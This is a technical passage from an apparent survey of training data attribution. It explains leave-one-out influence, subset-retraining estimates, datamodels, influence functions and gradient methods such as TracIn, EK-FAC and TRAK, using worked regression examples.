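In extremely wide networks the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. Such a network, trained until it fits its labels, ends up predicting

$$U_Q(0)+K_{QS}K_{SS}^{-1}\,(y-U_S(0)),$$

which is kernel regression on whatever the untrained network got wrong. The two-point example therefore carries over exactly if the network starts by predicting 0 everywhere and its tangent kernel has the values given above.

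Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. After training for a time $t$, the matrix that maps labels to training predictions is $I-e^{-tK_{SS}/n}$. In the two-point example, raising the first label by one unit raises the prediction for the second point by at most 0.19, at $t\approx2.2$. The effect then fades to zero as the network fits the second label, so influence between training examples can be temporary. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, keeps this influence from fading completely. Litman and Guo show that, for a linear model that starts at zero, weight decay leads to kernel regression with a penalty.

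This limit also shows how much fitted noise harms unseen predictions. If every training label contains independent random noise with the same variance, the noise in a query's prediction has that variance multiplied by the sum of the query's squared transfer weights. In the two-point example the weights are 0.667 and 0.267, so the query's prediction has 52% of the noise variance, while each training prediction has all of it. If this sum is very small for typical unseen queries, the model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

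### Training errors that no test prediction can show

The tangent kernels of practical-sized networks change a lot during training, and Litman and Guo's main results allow for this. They first prove that some directions of training error cannot affect any test prediction. A direction is a pattern of errors across the training set, such as "too high on example 1 and too low on example 2 by the same amount".

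The simplest case is two identical photographs with the labels 1 and 0. The network must give both the same output, and the best compromise is 0.5. That is 0.5 too low for the copy labelled 1 and 0.5 too high for the copy labelled 0. The two errors push every parameter in opposite directions and cancel. They still add to the training loss, but they don't move the parameters, so they can't change a test prediction.

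The general proof works the same way. For any pattern of errors, Litman and Guo add up the loss that training would remove from it over the whole run. This total is an integral of squared parameter movements, so it is zero only if the pattern almost never moves the parameters. The test-train kernel acts on training errors through those same movements, so a pattern whose total is zero also has no effect on any test prediction. They call the set of such patterns the reservoir.

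The result covers errors that training leaves uncorrected, so it doesn't imply that memorised labels are harmless. If the train-train kernel is invertible at any point in the run, which is the usual condition for fitting arbitrary labels, the reservoir is empty. Litman and Guo give a weaker bound for patterns that training barely reduces, whose effect on test predictions is small but not zero. Their description of benign overfitting as noise trapped in the reservoir is therefore too strong for a network that has fitted all its labels. In such a network, the noise reaches unseen queries through the transfer weights, and its effect depends on how large those weights are.

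The second theorem concerns the errors that training does correct. Under squared loss, over any stretch of training, the change in the test outputs equals a fixed matrix times the change in the training outputs. When the kernel never changes, this matrix is $K_{QS}K_{SS}^{-1}$, the table of transfer weights. Otherwise it depends on how both kernels evolved. In an experiment where the kernel drifted by up to 4.8 times its initial size, the matrix predicted the changes in test outputs with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. The theorem is exact, so the remaining error presumably comes from finite training steps and numerical approximation.

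Both results assume that the network's output is a smooth (twice continuously differentiable) function of its parameters, that the loss is convex in the outputs, and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. The exact coupling also requires a quadratic loss, such as squared error. With the losses that classifiers and language models normally use, part of the test movement may not follow from the training movement. Neither result assumes anything about where the data came from.

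Despite the high correlation, watching the training outputs isn't enough to work out test predictions. The matrix includes the test-train kernel, so computing it requires the network's gradients on the test inputs throughout the run. Litman and Guo construct two networks that have identical outputs and gradients on every training example at every moment but change differently on an unseen example.

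The theorem also leaves a gap for data attribution, because it describes a single training run and influence compares two. Litman and Guo split the effect of replacing an example into two parts. The first is the change in the error signal at the start of training, propagated to the query along the original run. The second is the change in how all the other errors propagate, since a different example sends the network along a different path. The second part is zero when only a label changes in a very wide network. In an ordinary network it need not be small, and a low training error does not limit it.

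### The query that reveals most about a training example

In *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023), Ye, Borovykh and colleagues ask which query best reveals whether an example was in the training set. They compare the whole distribution of predictions when the model is trained with and without the example. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when samples from one distribution are easy to tell apart from samples from the other.

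To compute it without retraining, they model the network as a Gaussian process, which gives every query a mean prediction and a variance. The mean is the kernel regression prediction, with the variance of the label noise in place of $\lambda$. For the two-point example with a noise variance of 0.1, adding the first point has these effects:

| Query | Change in mean prediction | Standard deviation afterwards | Divergence |
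|---|---|---|---|
| First training point | 0.48 | 0.30 | 4.10 |
| Unseen query | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Second training point | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.005 |

The unseen query moves about two-thirds as far as the first point but reveals far less, because its prediction remains uncertain.

Ye and colleagues prove that the added example is a stationary query, meaning that a tiny change to the query there doesn't change the divergence to first order. The proof assumes that every training input has a kernel value of 1 with itself, and that the kernel is flat where its two inputs coincide. The common Gaussian-shaped kernel meets both conditions, and so does their neural network kernel when all inputs have the same length. In a Gaussian process, the new label carries information only about the function's value at its own input, and affects other predictions only through that value, so no other query, or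 set of queries, can reveal more. This makes the point a maximum, which stationarity alone doesn't establish.

Their image experiments support this. They added random patterns of varying strength to a training image, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or plane, and used the result as the query. For all 70 images, the divergence under the Gaussian process peaked at the unaltered image. They also trained real networks and measured how well an outsider could guess from the predictions whether the image had been in the training set. Pattern strengths ran from −50 to 50, with 0 being the unaltered image, and guessing worked best at −2.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.0. So the most revealing query for a trained network was close to the training image, though not always identical.

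An exception appeared when all images were rescaled using the average and spread of the training set. Adding one image then slightly alters every other image, so the training sets with and without it differ in more than one example. In this case, a darker version of the added image revealed slightly more than the image itself did.

This may seem to contradict linear regression, where the bad example at $x=9$ moved the prediction at the unseen $x=15$ further than its own. But the furthest-moving prediction isn't necessarily the most revealing one. Linear regression uses the dot product of two inputs as its kernel. Doubling a query's input list doubles the change in its mean prediction, but it also doubles the standard deviation, and Ye and colleagues show that the divergence stays the same. Cook's bound makes the same correction by measuring changes in standard errors. (The dot product fails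 both conditions of the stationarity theorem, but the argument about information still applies.)

The query whose prediction moves most can also be close to the added point. With a Gaussian-shaped kernel, $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, and one training point at 0, adding a second at 0.5 with no penalty moves the prediction at $x=1$ by 1.57 times as much as the prediction at 0.5, because the first training point constrains the function on one side only. The prediction at $x=5$ barely changes, since that query is unlike both training points. Ye and colleagues prove that the added point generally isn't the query whose prediction moves most, except in special cases, such as when it lies far from all the other data. They saw the same thing on CIFAR-10 when they searched for the query whose mean prediction changed most. That query usually resembled the added image without being identical to it, and in more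 than half of 50 trials it was noticeably worse than the added image itself for guessing whether that image had been in the training set.

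## Measuring influence by retraining on random subsets

Linear and kernel regression have formulas that give leave-one-out influence without retraining. Ordinary neural networks have no such formula, so the direct approach is to train one model with an example and one without it, then compare the two models. But two networks trained on identical data differ by chance, and in a large dataset this difference is usually much larger than the effect of one example. Zhang and colleagues therefore considered single pairs of models too noisy to use.

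Averaging over many runs removes the noise but takes a great deal of computation. Feldman and Zhang note that estimating one example's influence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires about $1/\sigma^2$ models trained without that example. Those models can't be reused for other examples, so a dataset of $n$ examples needs about $n/\sigma^2$ runs, which is millions for 50,000 examples and a $\sigma$ of 0.1. One of their runs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, took about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU), so a million runs would take about 450 years. An earlier attempt to find single training images that influence single test images had failed even on MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, although Feldman and Zhang later found 35 such pairs there.

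### One set of models for every pair

Feldman and Zhang's solution is to leave out many examples at once:

1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Record whether each model answers each query correctly.
4. To find the influence of example $i$ on a query, split the models into those whose subset contained $i$ and those whose subset did not. Subtract the second group's accuracy on the query from the first group's.

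With $I_k$ for the $k$-th subset and $h_k$ for the model trained on it, the estimate for a query $q=(x,y)$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}(i,q)=\Pr_k[h_k(x)=y\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_k[h_k(x)=y\mid i\notin I_k].$$

The two groups of models also differ in their other training examples, but only at random, so those differences average out. The fourth step needs no new training, so one set of models is enough to compute the whole influence matrix.

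The result is an average of leave-one-out influences in smaller datasets. Each one compares training on $m-1$ random other examples with training on the same examples plus example $i$. Larger subsets bring the average closer to the influence in the full dataset, but leave fewer models trained without the example. Feldman and Zhang used 70% subsets, with 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Each CIFAR-100 photograph is therefore in the training data of about 2,800 models and missing from about 1,200. At four hours each, the 4,000 models take 16,000 GPU-hours, or a little under two years on a single GPU.

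Using smaller datasets also changes what the method can find. In linear regression, two copies of a bad example hid each other from leave-one-out. A 70% subset is missing any given copy 30% of the time, and in those subsets the other copy's effect becomes visible. So the subset estimate can be much larger than the full-data influence even with unlimited models. (Feldman and Zhang liken the 50% version to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. But an average that weights all subsets equally is a different rule, the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each subset size.)

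### How large the errors are

Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2},\qquad p=\min\!\left(\frac mn,\;1-\frac mn\right).$$

The first two terms come from averaging over a limited number of models in each group. The last term accounts for the chance that a group has very few models, and it is negligible here. The number of training examples appears only through the fraction $m/n$, so a larger dataset doesn't require more models. With 70% subsets, the bound on the typical error is 0.035 for 4,000 models and 0.049 for 2,000.

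The real errors are smaller. The proof uses half the models for each group, while in practice Feldman and Zhang use every model for both. The proof also allows for groups half as large as expected. The standard deviation calculated directly from the expected group sizes is at most 0.017 for 4,000 models and 0.024 for 2,000, and it is lower for queries that the models nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong.

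But this is the error of a single estimate, and CIFAR-100 has 500 million pairs of training and test photographs. Some estimates will be several standard deviations too high by chance, and a search for the largest influences will pick out many of them. To check for this, Feldman and Zhang ran the procedure twice, with 2,000 models each time, and chose a cutoff of 0.15. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set appeared in the other. Agreement was clearly worse around a cutoff of 0.1.

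Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models on each of three text collections, using 25% subsets of about two million documents. Separate groups of 96 models were enough to rank the documents' self-influence in nearly the same order. This agreement supports the self-influence estimates, which are the largest values, but gives weaker support to the estimates of influence between different documents. When the estimated influence of a training document on an unseen one was below 0.02, the researchers could see no relationship between the two texts.

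As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 photographs with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The earlier layers had already learned from every photograph, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer removed very little of its effect.

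### Training queries that some models never saw

Feldman and Zhang use a training example as a query only to measure its influence on itself, and take all their other queries from the test set. Zhang and colleagues also define the same estimate for training queries, and Meeus and colleagues use it to fill a square matrix. The off-diagonal entries of that matrix mix two kinds of influence.

Suppose the query is training example $j$. With 70% subsets, $j$ is missing from about 30% of them, whether or not they contain $i$. Write $\alpha=m/n$ for the share of examples in each subset. The estimate is then approximately

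$$\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}(i,j)\;\approx\;\alpha\times(\text{influence when } j \text{ is in the subset})\;+\;(1-\alpha)\times(\text{influence when } j \text{ is not}).$$

Only the first part is cross-influence as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, with the query in the training set throughout. They credit the definition to Kulynych and colleagues. The second part is influence on an unseen query. If the models fit all their training labels, the first part is zero and the estimate is 0.3 times the unseen influence.

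Here is an invented example in which photograph $i$ closely resembles the query:

| Models | Accuracy with photograph $i$ | Accuracy without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the query | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Not trained on the query | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All models, 70% subsets | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The 0.18 comes entirely from models trained without the query. Photograph $i$ makes no difference to models trained with the query, so reading the 0.18 as cross-influence would wrongly suggest that photograph $i$ helps models fit a photograph they are already training on. With the same accuracies, the estimate would be 0.30 for 50% subsets and 0.45 for 25% subsets.

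The diagonal doesn't have this problem, because the example and the query are the same and are always left out together. Comparisons along a row are therefore misleading, since only the off-diagonal entries are diluted. Near-duplicates are an exception, because a photograph's effect on itself also shrinks when its near-duplicate is in the subset. This may be why the near-duplicate that Meeus and colleagues found was as influential as the photograph itself.

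The 0.3 rule depends on the models fitting their training labels and on measuring accuracy. With loss, the first part need not be zero, because an image classifier that is right about a training photograph in every run can still become more confident when a similar one is added to the data. Language models may not come close to fitting their training data. The ones Zhang and colleagues trained predicted between 44% and 66% of tokens correctly in their training text, depending on the collection, and between 28% and 50% in unseen text. In such cases both parts may matter, and the pooled estimate doesn't separate them.

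Separating them takes no extra training, only splitting the models by whether they trained on the query as well as by whether they trained on example $i$. With 4,000 models and 70% subsets, about 1,960 trained on both, 840 on only $i$, 840 on only the query and 360 on neither. Among models that trained on the query, comparing those with and without $i$ gives cross-influence. The same comparison among the remaining models gives influence on the query as an unseen example. Splitting makes the estimates less precise, and the largest possible standard deviation for the unseen case rises from 0.017 to 0.031. With 50% subsets, it would be 0.022, because all four groups would have about 1,000 models.

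Pooling is sometimes the right choice. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how leaving out one example changes an attacker's ability to tell whether another was in the training data, which requires models trained with and without that second example.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, do split the models by whether they trained on the query. Their main aim is to predict what a model would output on a query if someone trained it on any given subset. A datamodel makes this prediction from nothing but the list of examples in the subset. They use a linear one,

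$$g(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i,$$

where each weight $\theta_i$ is the predicted change in the output from adding example $i$. Every query gets its own set of weights. To find them, Ilyas and colleagues train networks on many random subsets and run a regression in which each trained network is one data point. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.

They predict the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the network answers correctly. They prefer it to accuracy because it also reflects the network's confidence, and because least squares works poorly on yes-or-no outcomes.

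For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on 50% subsets and even more on smaller ones. With a small network and fast code, each run took 17 seconds, so the 300,000 took about 1,400 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the time for Feldman and Zhang's 4,000 larger networks on older hardware. For new random subsets, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the real ones, averaged over 100 networks per subset. When the researchers removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96. For a fifth of the test images they examined, they could use the datamodels to find fewer than 40 training images whose removal would make the networks misclassify the test image. Ilyas and colleagues say they have little justification for why a linear function should work this well.

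Ilyas and colleagues prove that with 50% subsets and enough models, Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates equal, up to a constant factor, the weights of a linear datamodel for accuracy fitted without a penalty. In practice, datamodels fitted without a penalty to 300,000 networks predicted new outputs worse than datamodels fitted with a well-chosen penalty to only 10,000.

When the query is a training example, Ilyas and colleagues fit the weights only to networks that did not train on it. A linear datamodel fitted to all the networks could include a weight for the query's own presence, but it couldn't represent how the other weights shrink when the query is present. Excluding the networks that trained on the query avoids this problem, but discards half the networks when the subsets are 50% of the training set. The fitted weights therefore describe out-of-sample influence, even though the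 query comes from the training set. They contain no self-influence, because the query is absent from every subset used in the fit.

Subset size also affects the weights. If the query is a photograph of a plane against a blue sky and the dataset has many like it, a large subset will almost always contain enough of them that no single one seems to matter, even though removing them all would have an effect. Small subsets sometimes contain none of these photographs, and the datamodel then spreads the effect across the group. For an unusual photograph that depends on two or three others, large subsets work better because they make the few that matter easier to pick out. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fit with 10% and 50% subsets could identify quite different training images as influential for the same query.

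### Changes that an average misses

Both methods estimate changes in an average, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call expected influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead compare the whole distributions of outputs from training with an example and training without it. They can measure the difference by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

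These measures can disagree about which example matters most. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the mean prediction on a query the most, but a different point had the largest influence by Wasserstein distance. Removing that second point shifted the mean only modestly and made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified training images whose removal should reduce the variance without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed this.

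Measuring the change in variance between training runs adds nothing when the output is either right or wrong, because the probability of a right answer determines the variance. It matters for outputs such as the loss or the margin. But a standard subset experiment can't measure this change, because its models differ in their training data as well as in their random starting values. Separating these two sources of variance would require several runs on each subset.

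Treating the outcome of training as a distribution also affects how researchers should judge methods that estimate influence without retraining. Earlier studies had found that such methods predict leave-one-out retraining badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because a method can be right about how the distribution shifts and still fail to match one retrained model. A common test, the linear datamodelling score, avoids this problem by checking whether a method correctly ranks the average effects of random subsets of the training data. But because the score uses only averages, a method could score well while missing every change in variance.

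## Estimating influence from gradients and sampled models

When a model is too expensive to train more than once, researchers use the trained model to estimate how it would have differed without a given example. Most of these methods are based on the influence function, which the statisticians Jaeckel and Hampel introduced in the early 1970s and Koh and Liang brought to deep learning. The influence function's errors can be far larger on seen queries than on unseen ones.

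### The influence function

The gradient $g_i$ of the loss on training example $i$ lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases, and $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the query. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, because otherwise a small step could still reduce the total loss. Now lower the weight of example $i$ from 1 to $1-\delta$. The total gradient becomes $-\delta g_i$. Moving the parameters by $\Delta\theta$ changes it by about $H\Delta\theta$, so the balance returns when $\Delta\theta=\delta H^{-1}g_i$. The loss on the query then rises by about $g_q^\top\Delta\theta$. Setting $\delta=1$ extrapolates from this small change to a full deletion:

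$$\mathrm{infl}(i,q)\;\approx\;g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the same derivation with the opposite sign, so a positive score means harm.

When the query is the training example itself, the two gradients are the same and the score becomes

$$g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i=\big\|H^{-1/2}g_i\big\|^2.$$

This is a squared length, so it can't be negative. For any other query, the score is a dot product of two different vectors and can have either sign.

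The squared length exists only if $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the total loss curves upwards in every direction. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that neural network training often stops short of a minimum, where the loss can curve downwards in some directions. An example whose gradient lies along such a direction gets a negative self-influence, as if training on it had made the model worse at predicting it. The usual fix is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the network's outputs and has no directions of downward curvature. Adding a small positive number to its diagonal, called damping, then makes it positive definite.

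### Five points with and without retraining

The five-point regression shows how large the errors can be, because its exact influences are known. The last example, at $x=9$, has a leverage $h$ of 0.92. For squared error, the influence function multiplies the transfer weight by that example's ordinary residual, −0.72, instead of its leave-one-out residual, −9. The ordinary residual is smaller by a factor of $1-h$, so the estimate is too small by

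$$\frac{1}{1-h}=\frac{1}{0.08}=12.5$$

for every query, seen or unseen. At the unseen $x=15$ it gives −1.18 instead of −14.76, and at the example's own position it gives −0.66 instead of −8.28.

Seen and unseen queries come apart when the loss replaces the prediction. The estimate is then twice the product of the transfer weight, the finished model's error on the training example and its error on the query. For the last example's influence on itself, both errors are the ordinary residual, so the estimate is $2h(1-h)^2e_{-i}^2=0.95$. The true value is $h(2-h)e_{-i}^2=80.48$, and the ratio is

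$$\frac{2-h}{2(1-h)^2}=\frac{1.08}{0.0128}\approx 84.$$

| Query | True influence of the last example on the loss | First-order estimate | True value divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last example itself ($x=9$, label 0) | 80.48 | 0.95 | 84 |
| Unseen, $x=9$, label 9 | −68.6 | −11.0 | 6.25 |
| Unseen, $x=15$, label 15 | −217.9 | −34.9 | 6.25 |
| Unseen, $x=15$, label 5 | 77.3 | −11.2 | wrong sign |

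Training on the last example reduced the model's error on it from 9 to 0.72, and the self-influence estimate uses the reduced error twice. On an unseen query at the same position with the label 9, the finished model's error is 8.28, so the estimate of the example's influence on that query uses only one misleadingly small error.

The last row shows a failure that can't happen on the diagonal. Including the example moves the prediction at $x=15$ from 15 to 0.24. If the label is 5, the prediction gets closer to the label but overshoots it. Near the finished model, giving the example slightly less weight would move the prediction back toward 5, so the estimate wrongly classes the example as harmful.

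### What holds for groups of examples

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, analysed how these errors behave when a group of examples is removed from the training set. They considered models with a convex loss and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large parameters. They compared the influence function with a single Newton step, a more accurate estimate that recomputes the Hessian without the removed examples and is exact for squared error.

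For the removed examples' own total loss, they prove that the Newton estimate is at least as large as the influence function's and at most

$$1+\frac{3\sigma}{2\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

times as large, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the training loss without the penalty. The result assumes that the curvature changes smoothly with the parameters, and it ignores terms that shrink like $1/\lambda^3$. Up to those terms, influence functions therefore underestimate the effect on the removed examples' own loss. This explains why they had given estimates of leave-one-out cross-validation error that were too low. The multiplier has the same form as the ratio in the five-point regression: putting $h/(1-h)=11.5$ in place of $\sigma/\lambda$ gives 84.

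No such guarantee exists for test predictions. Koh and colleagues show that a group's estimated effect on a test prediction can be zero when its Newton estimate is large, and they built an artificial dataset in which the two had opposite signs. This requires a group of different examples. For a single example, or $m$ identical copies of one, the Newton estimate is the influence function's divided by $1-mh$, whatever the test query. (In a classifier, $h$ also includes the curvature of the loss at that example.)

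On real data, the estimates were more accurate than the theory guarantees. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose most of the groups to be coherent, such as clusters of similar examples, to make the approximation as bad as possible. Still, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 for test predictions, test losses and the removed examples' own losses. The sizes of the estimates were often far off, and they were usually too small, except for groups that had been raising the test loss.

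The regression formulas may explain this exception. If a query's label equals the leave-one-out prediction, the true harm from a single example with leverage $h$ is $1/(2(1-h))$ times the estimate. This factor is 6.25 for a leverage of 0.92 but below 1 for any leverage under one half, so the influence function overestimates this kind of harm for ordinary examples.

### Rescaled influence functions

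The influence estimate for a single example is too small by a known factor, so we can correct it by multiplying by that factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, estimate each example's effect on the parameters with its own Newton step. For models such as logistic regression, this means dividing the ordinary influence function by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. Computing $h$ takes one extra multiplication by $H^{-1}$ per example. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they add up the rescaled effects of its members.

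In linear regression this recovers the exact leave-one-out parameters, so every prediction in the five-point example is correct. The loss is correct only if recalculated from the new parameters. Multiplying the rescaled change by the slope of the loss at the finished model gives a self-influence of 11.9, still 6.75 times too small.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction with logistic regression on image, text and audio datasets, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates closely matched retraining for test predictions, test losses and the removed examples' own losses, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small. The gap was largest when the model had few training examples per parameter or the penalty was weak, since single examples then have high leverage. In another experiment, they labelled a test photograph of a car "truck" and added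 it to the training set. The ordinary influence function greatly underestimated how much this changed the model's output for that photograph, so it could miss deliberately planted data.

Rescaling doesn't solve masking, however. With two copies of the bad example in the regression, each has a leverage of 0.479 and an ordinary residual of −0.375. Including both lowers the fitted value at $x=9$ by 8.63. The ordinary estimate of this fall is 0.36. The rescaled estimate is only 0.69, because the correction for each copy is calculated as if the other stays in the regression. Koh and colleagues' formula for identical copies divides the ordinary estimate by $1-2h=0.042$ and gives the correct 8.63. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem bounds the gap between their estimate and a full Newton step for the group, but it requires different examples to overlap very little, which duplicates don't satisfy.

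### What TracIn, EK-FAC and TRAK change

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to store and even harder to invert. The main large-scale methods differ in what they use instead.

TracIn replaces the inverse Hessian with the size of a training step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from what happens when training uses one example. A step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, which reduces the loss on the query by about $\eta\,g_q^\top g_i$. Adding up these reductions over every step that used the example gives its score:

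$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i,q)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,g_q(\theta_t)^\top g_i(\theta_t).$$

In practice, Garima and colleagues compute the sum at a few checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this can reduce accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that the idealised version assumes training on one example at a time without momentum, which would be far too slow for modern networks. When the score measures a training example's influence on itself, every term is a squared gradient length, so the score can't be negative, whatever the Hessian.

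TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as measuring what an example actually contributed during training. It doesn't account for what the other examples would have contributed in its absence.

EK-FAC keeps the inverse Hessian but approximates it. As Zhu and Cangelosi explain, it starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix and treats each layer of the network separately. For each layer, it builds one matrix describing how the inputs vary together and another describing how the gradients at the outputs vary together, then combines them as if inputs and gradients were unrelated. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so this replaces a trillion-entry matrix with two matrices of a million entries each. The method then measures the actual size of the gradients along each direction defined by the two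 matrices, which corrects part of the error. With damping, self-influence is again a weighted squared length of the gradient.

TRAK changes the gradients as well. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, write it in the same form as the other methods. TRAK takes the gradient of the model's output instead of its loss. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. It shortens each gradient with a random projection to a list $\phi_i$ of manageable length, and stacks these lists into a table $\Phi$. For one trained model, the estimated effect of example $i$ on the query's output is

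$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\times(1-p_i).$$

This is linear regression with gradients as the inputs. The first part is a transfer weight, which becomes a leverage when the query is example $i$ itself, and $1-p_i$ takes the place of the ordinary residual. On the five-point data, the same calculation without the projection would give −1.18 at $x=15$, the same value as the influence function. The full method averages over several trained models. *TRAK* (2023) tested it on image classifiers, language models and a model that connects images to text, and says that how well the method works depends on how well a linear approximation fits the network.

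| Method | Gradient on the query | In place of $H^{-1}$ | Influence of a training example on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Loss, at several checkpoints | The step size | Sum of squared gradient lengths |
| EK-FAC | Loss, in the finished model | A damped layer-by-layer approximation | Weighted squared gradient length |
| TRAK | Log-odds of the correct label, projected | $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ | Leverage times $1-p_i$ |

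Which substitute is most accurate depends on the measure of influence it is compared against. Wei and colleagues argue that with only a finished model, it makes sense to measure how sensitive that model is to an example rather than how much the example contributed during training. They measured this sensitivity by continuing to train the model with and without the example, averaging over 100 random orderings of the data. The plain product of final gradients, which is TracIn with one checkpoint, matched this measure best after a little further training, but the match got worse as training continued. Methods that use a Hessian matched it more steadily, but never as closely as the gradient product did at its best. All the queries were test examples, and the matches were much weaker for image and text models than for small networks trained on tables of numbers.

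### Why gradients vanish on fitted examples

Wei and colleagues write the gradient of the loss on an example as the slope of the loss with respect to the output times the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. For squared error, the slope is proportional to the residual. For a classifier with log-odds output and $-\log p$ loss, the slope is $-(1-p)$. Both slopes go to zero as the model fits the label, however large the gradient of the output is.

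Suppose a network gives a training photograph's label a probability of 0.999 and an unseen query's label a probability of 0.6. The photograph's estimated influence on the query is multiplied by $0.001\times0.4=0.0004$. Its estimated influence on itself is multiplied by $0.001\times0.001$, which is 400 times smaller. The largest true influences are usually on the diagonal of the influence matrix, but the estimates there can be tiny. If the network gives the photograph's label a probability of exactly 1, every estimate in the photograph's column is zero.

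This can undermine the popular use of self-influence to find mislabelled data. Like the cat labelled "chair", mislabelled examples should score highly. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked MNIST's handwritten digits this way using a small network, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. But Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, got poor results from a larger network trained for 100 passes over 2,000 photographs, a fifth of which had random labels. They had to check about three-quarters of the photographs, in order of estimated self-influence, to find 80% of the wrong labels. They attribute this to mislabelled examples whose gradients were smaller than those of clean ones, as one would expect if the network had fitted the wrong labels closely.

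One remedy is to measure influence on an output, such as the log-odds or the margin, instead of the loss. This removes the query's slope, so the photograph's self-influence is multiplied by 0.001 instead of 0.000001. In the five-point regression, the estimate becomes 12.5 times too small instead of 84 times. The training example's own slope remains, but removing it too would leave only the leverage, which in linear regression is the same whether the label is right or wrong. Dividing by $1-h$ can compensate for the shrunken slope, unless the model fits exactly, in which case the slope and $1-h$ are both zero.

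The other remedy is to use earlier checkpoints, from before the model had fitted the example. The two training points from the section on kernel regression show what this achieves, if the unseen query also has the label 1. If training starts from a prediction of 0 and uses both points in every very small step, the sum over the whole run can be worked out exactly:

| Influence of the first point on | Leave-one-out | TracIn over the whole run | TracIn in the finished model only |
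|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The second training point | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The unseen query | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0 |

Including early checkpoints restores the scores, but they still don't measure leave-one-out influence. TracIn assigns the first point a third of the credit for fitting the second because steps on the first point produced a third of the loss reduction. The model would still have fitted the second point without the first. For each training query, the scores add up to the reduction in its loss during training, so they can be large even when the true cross-influence is zero.

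### Dividing by self-influence

Estimated influences have another problem, which is that a few training examples with very large gradients can come out near the top for almost any query. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that such outliers get inflated scores. The usual correction is to divide by the square roots of both self-influences:

$$\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{(g_q^\top H^{-1}g_q)\,(g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i)}}.$$

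The result lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It depends on the slopes of the loss only through their signs, so a nearly fitted example can still score highly.

This ratio was already used in linear regression. For the predictions at $x=9$ and $x=15$ it is 0.97, which is also the last example's effect at $x=15$ divided by its effect at $x=9$, with both measured in standard errors. Cook's bound on these effects is that the ratio can't exceed 1.

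Normalising matters most when the query comes from the training set. Ko and colleagues used training images as queries, to simulate test data that had leaked into training, and checked whether each method ranked the query image itself as the most influential. On CIFAR-10, TracIn did so for at most 6% of queries and influence functions for at most 45%. They explain that many other images had longer gradients pointing in a similar direction. With normalised scores from a single checkpoint, the query image would always rank first or tie for first, because its score would be 1, the maximum.

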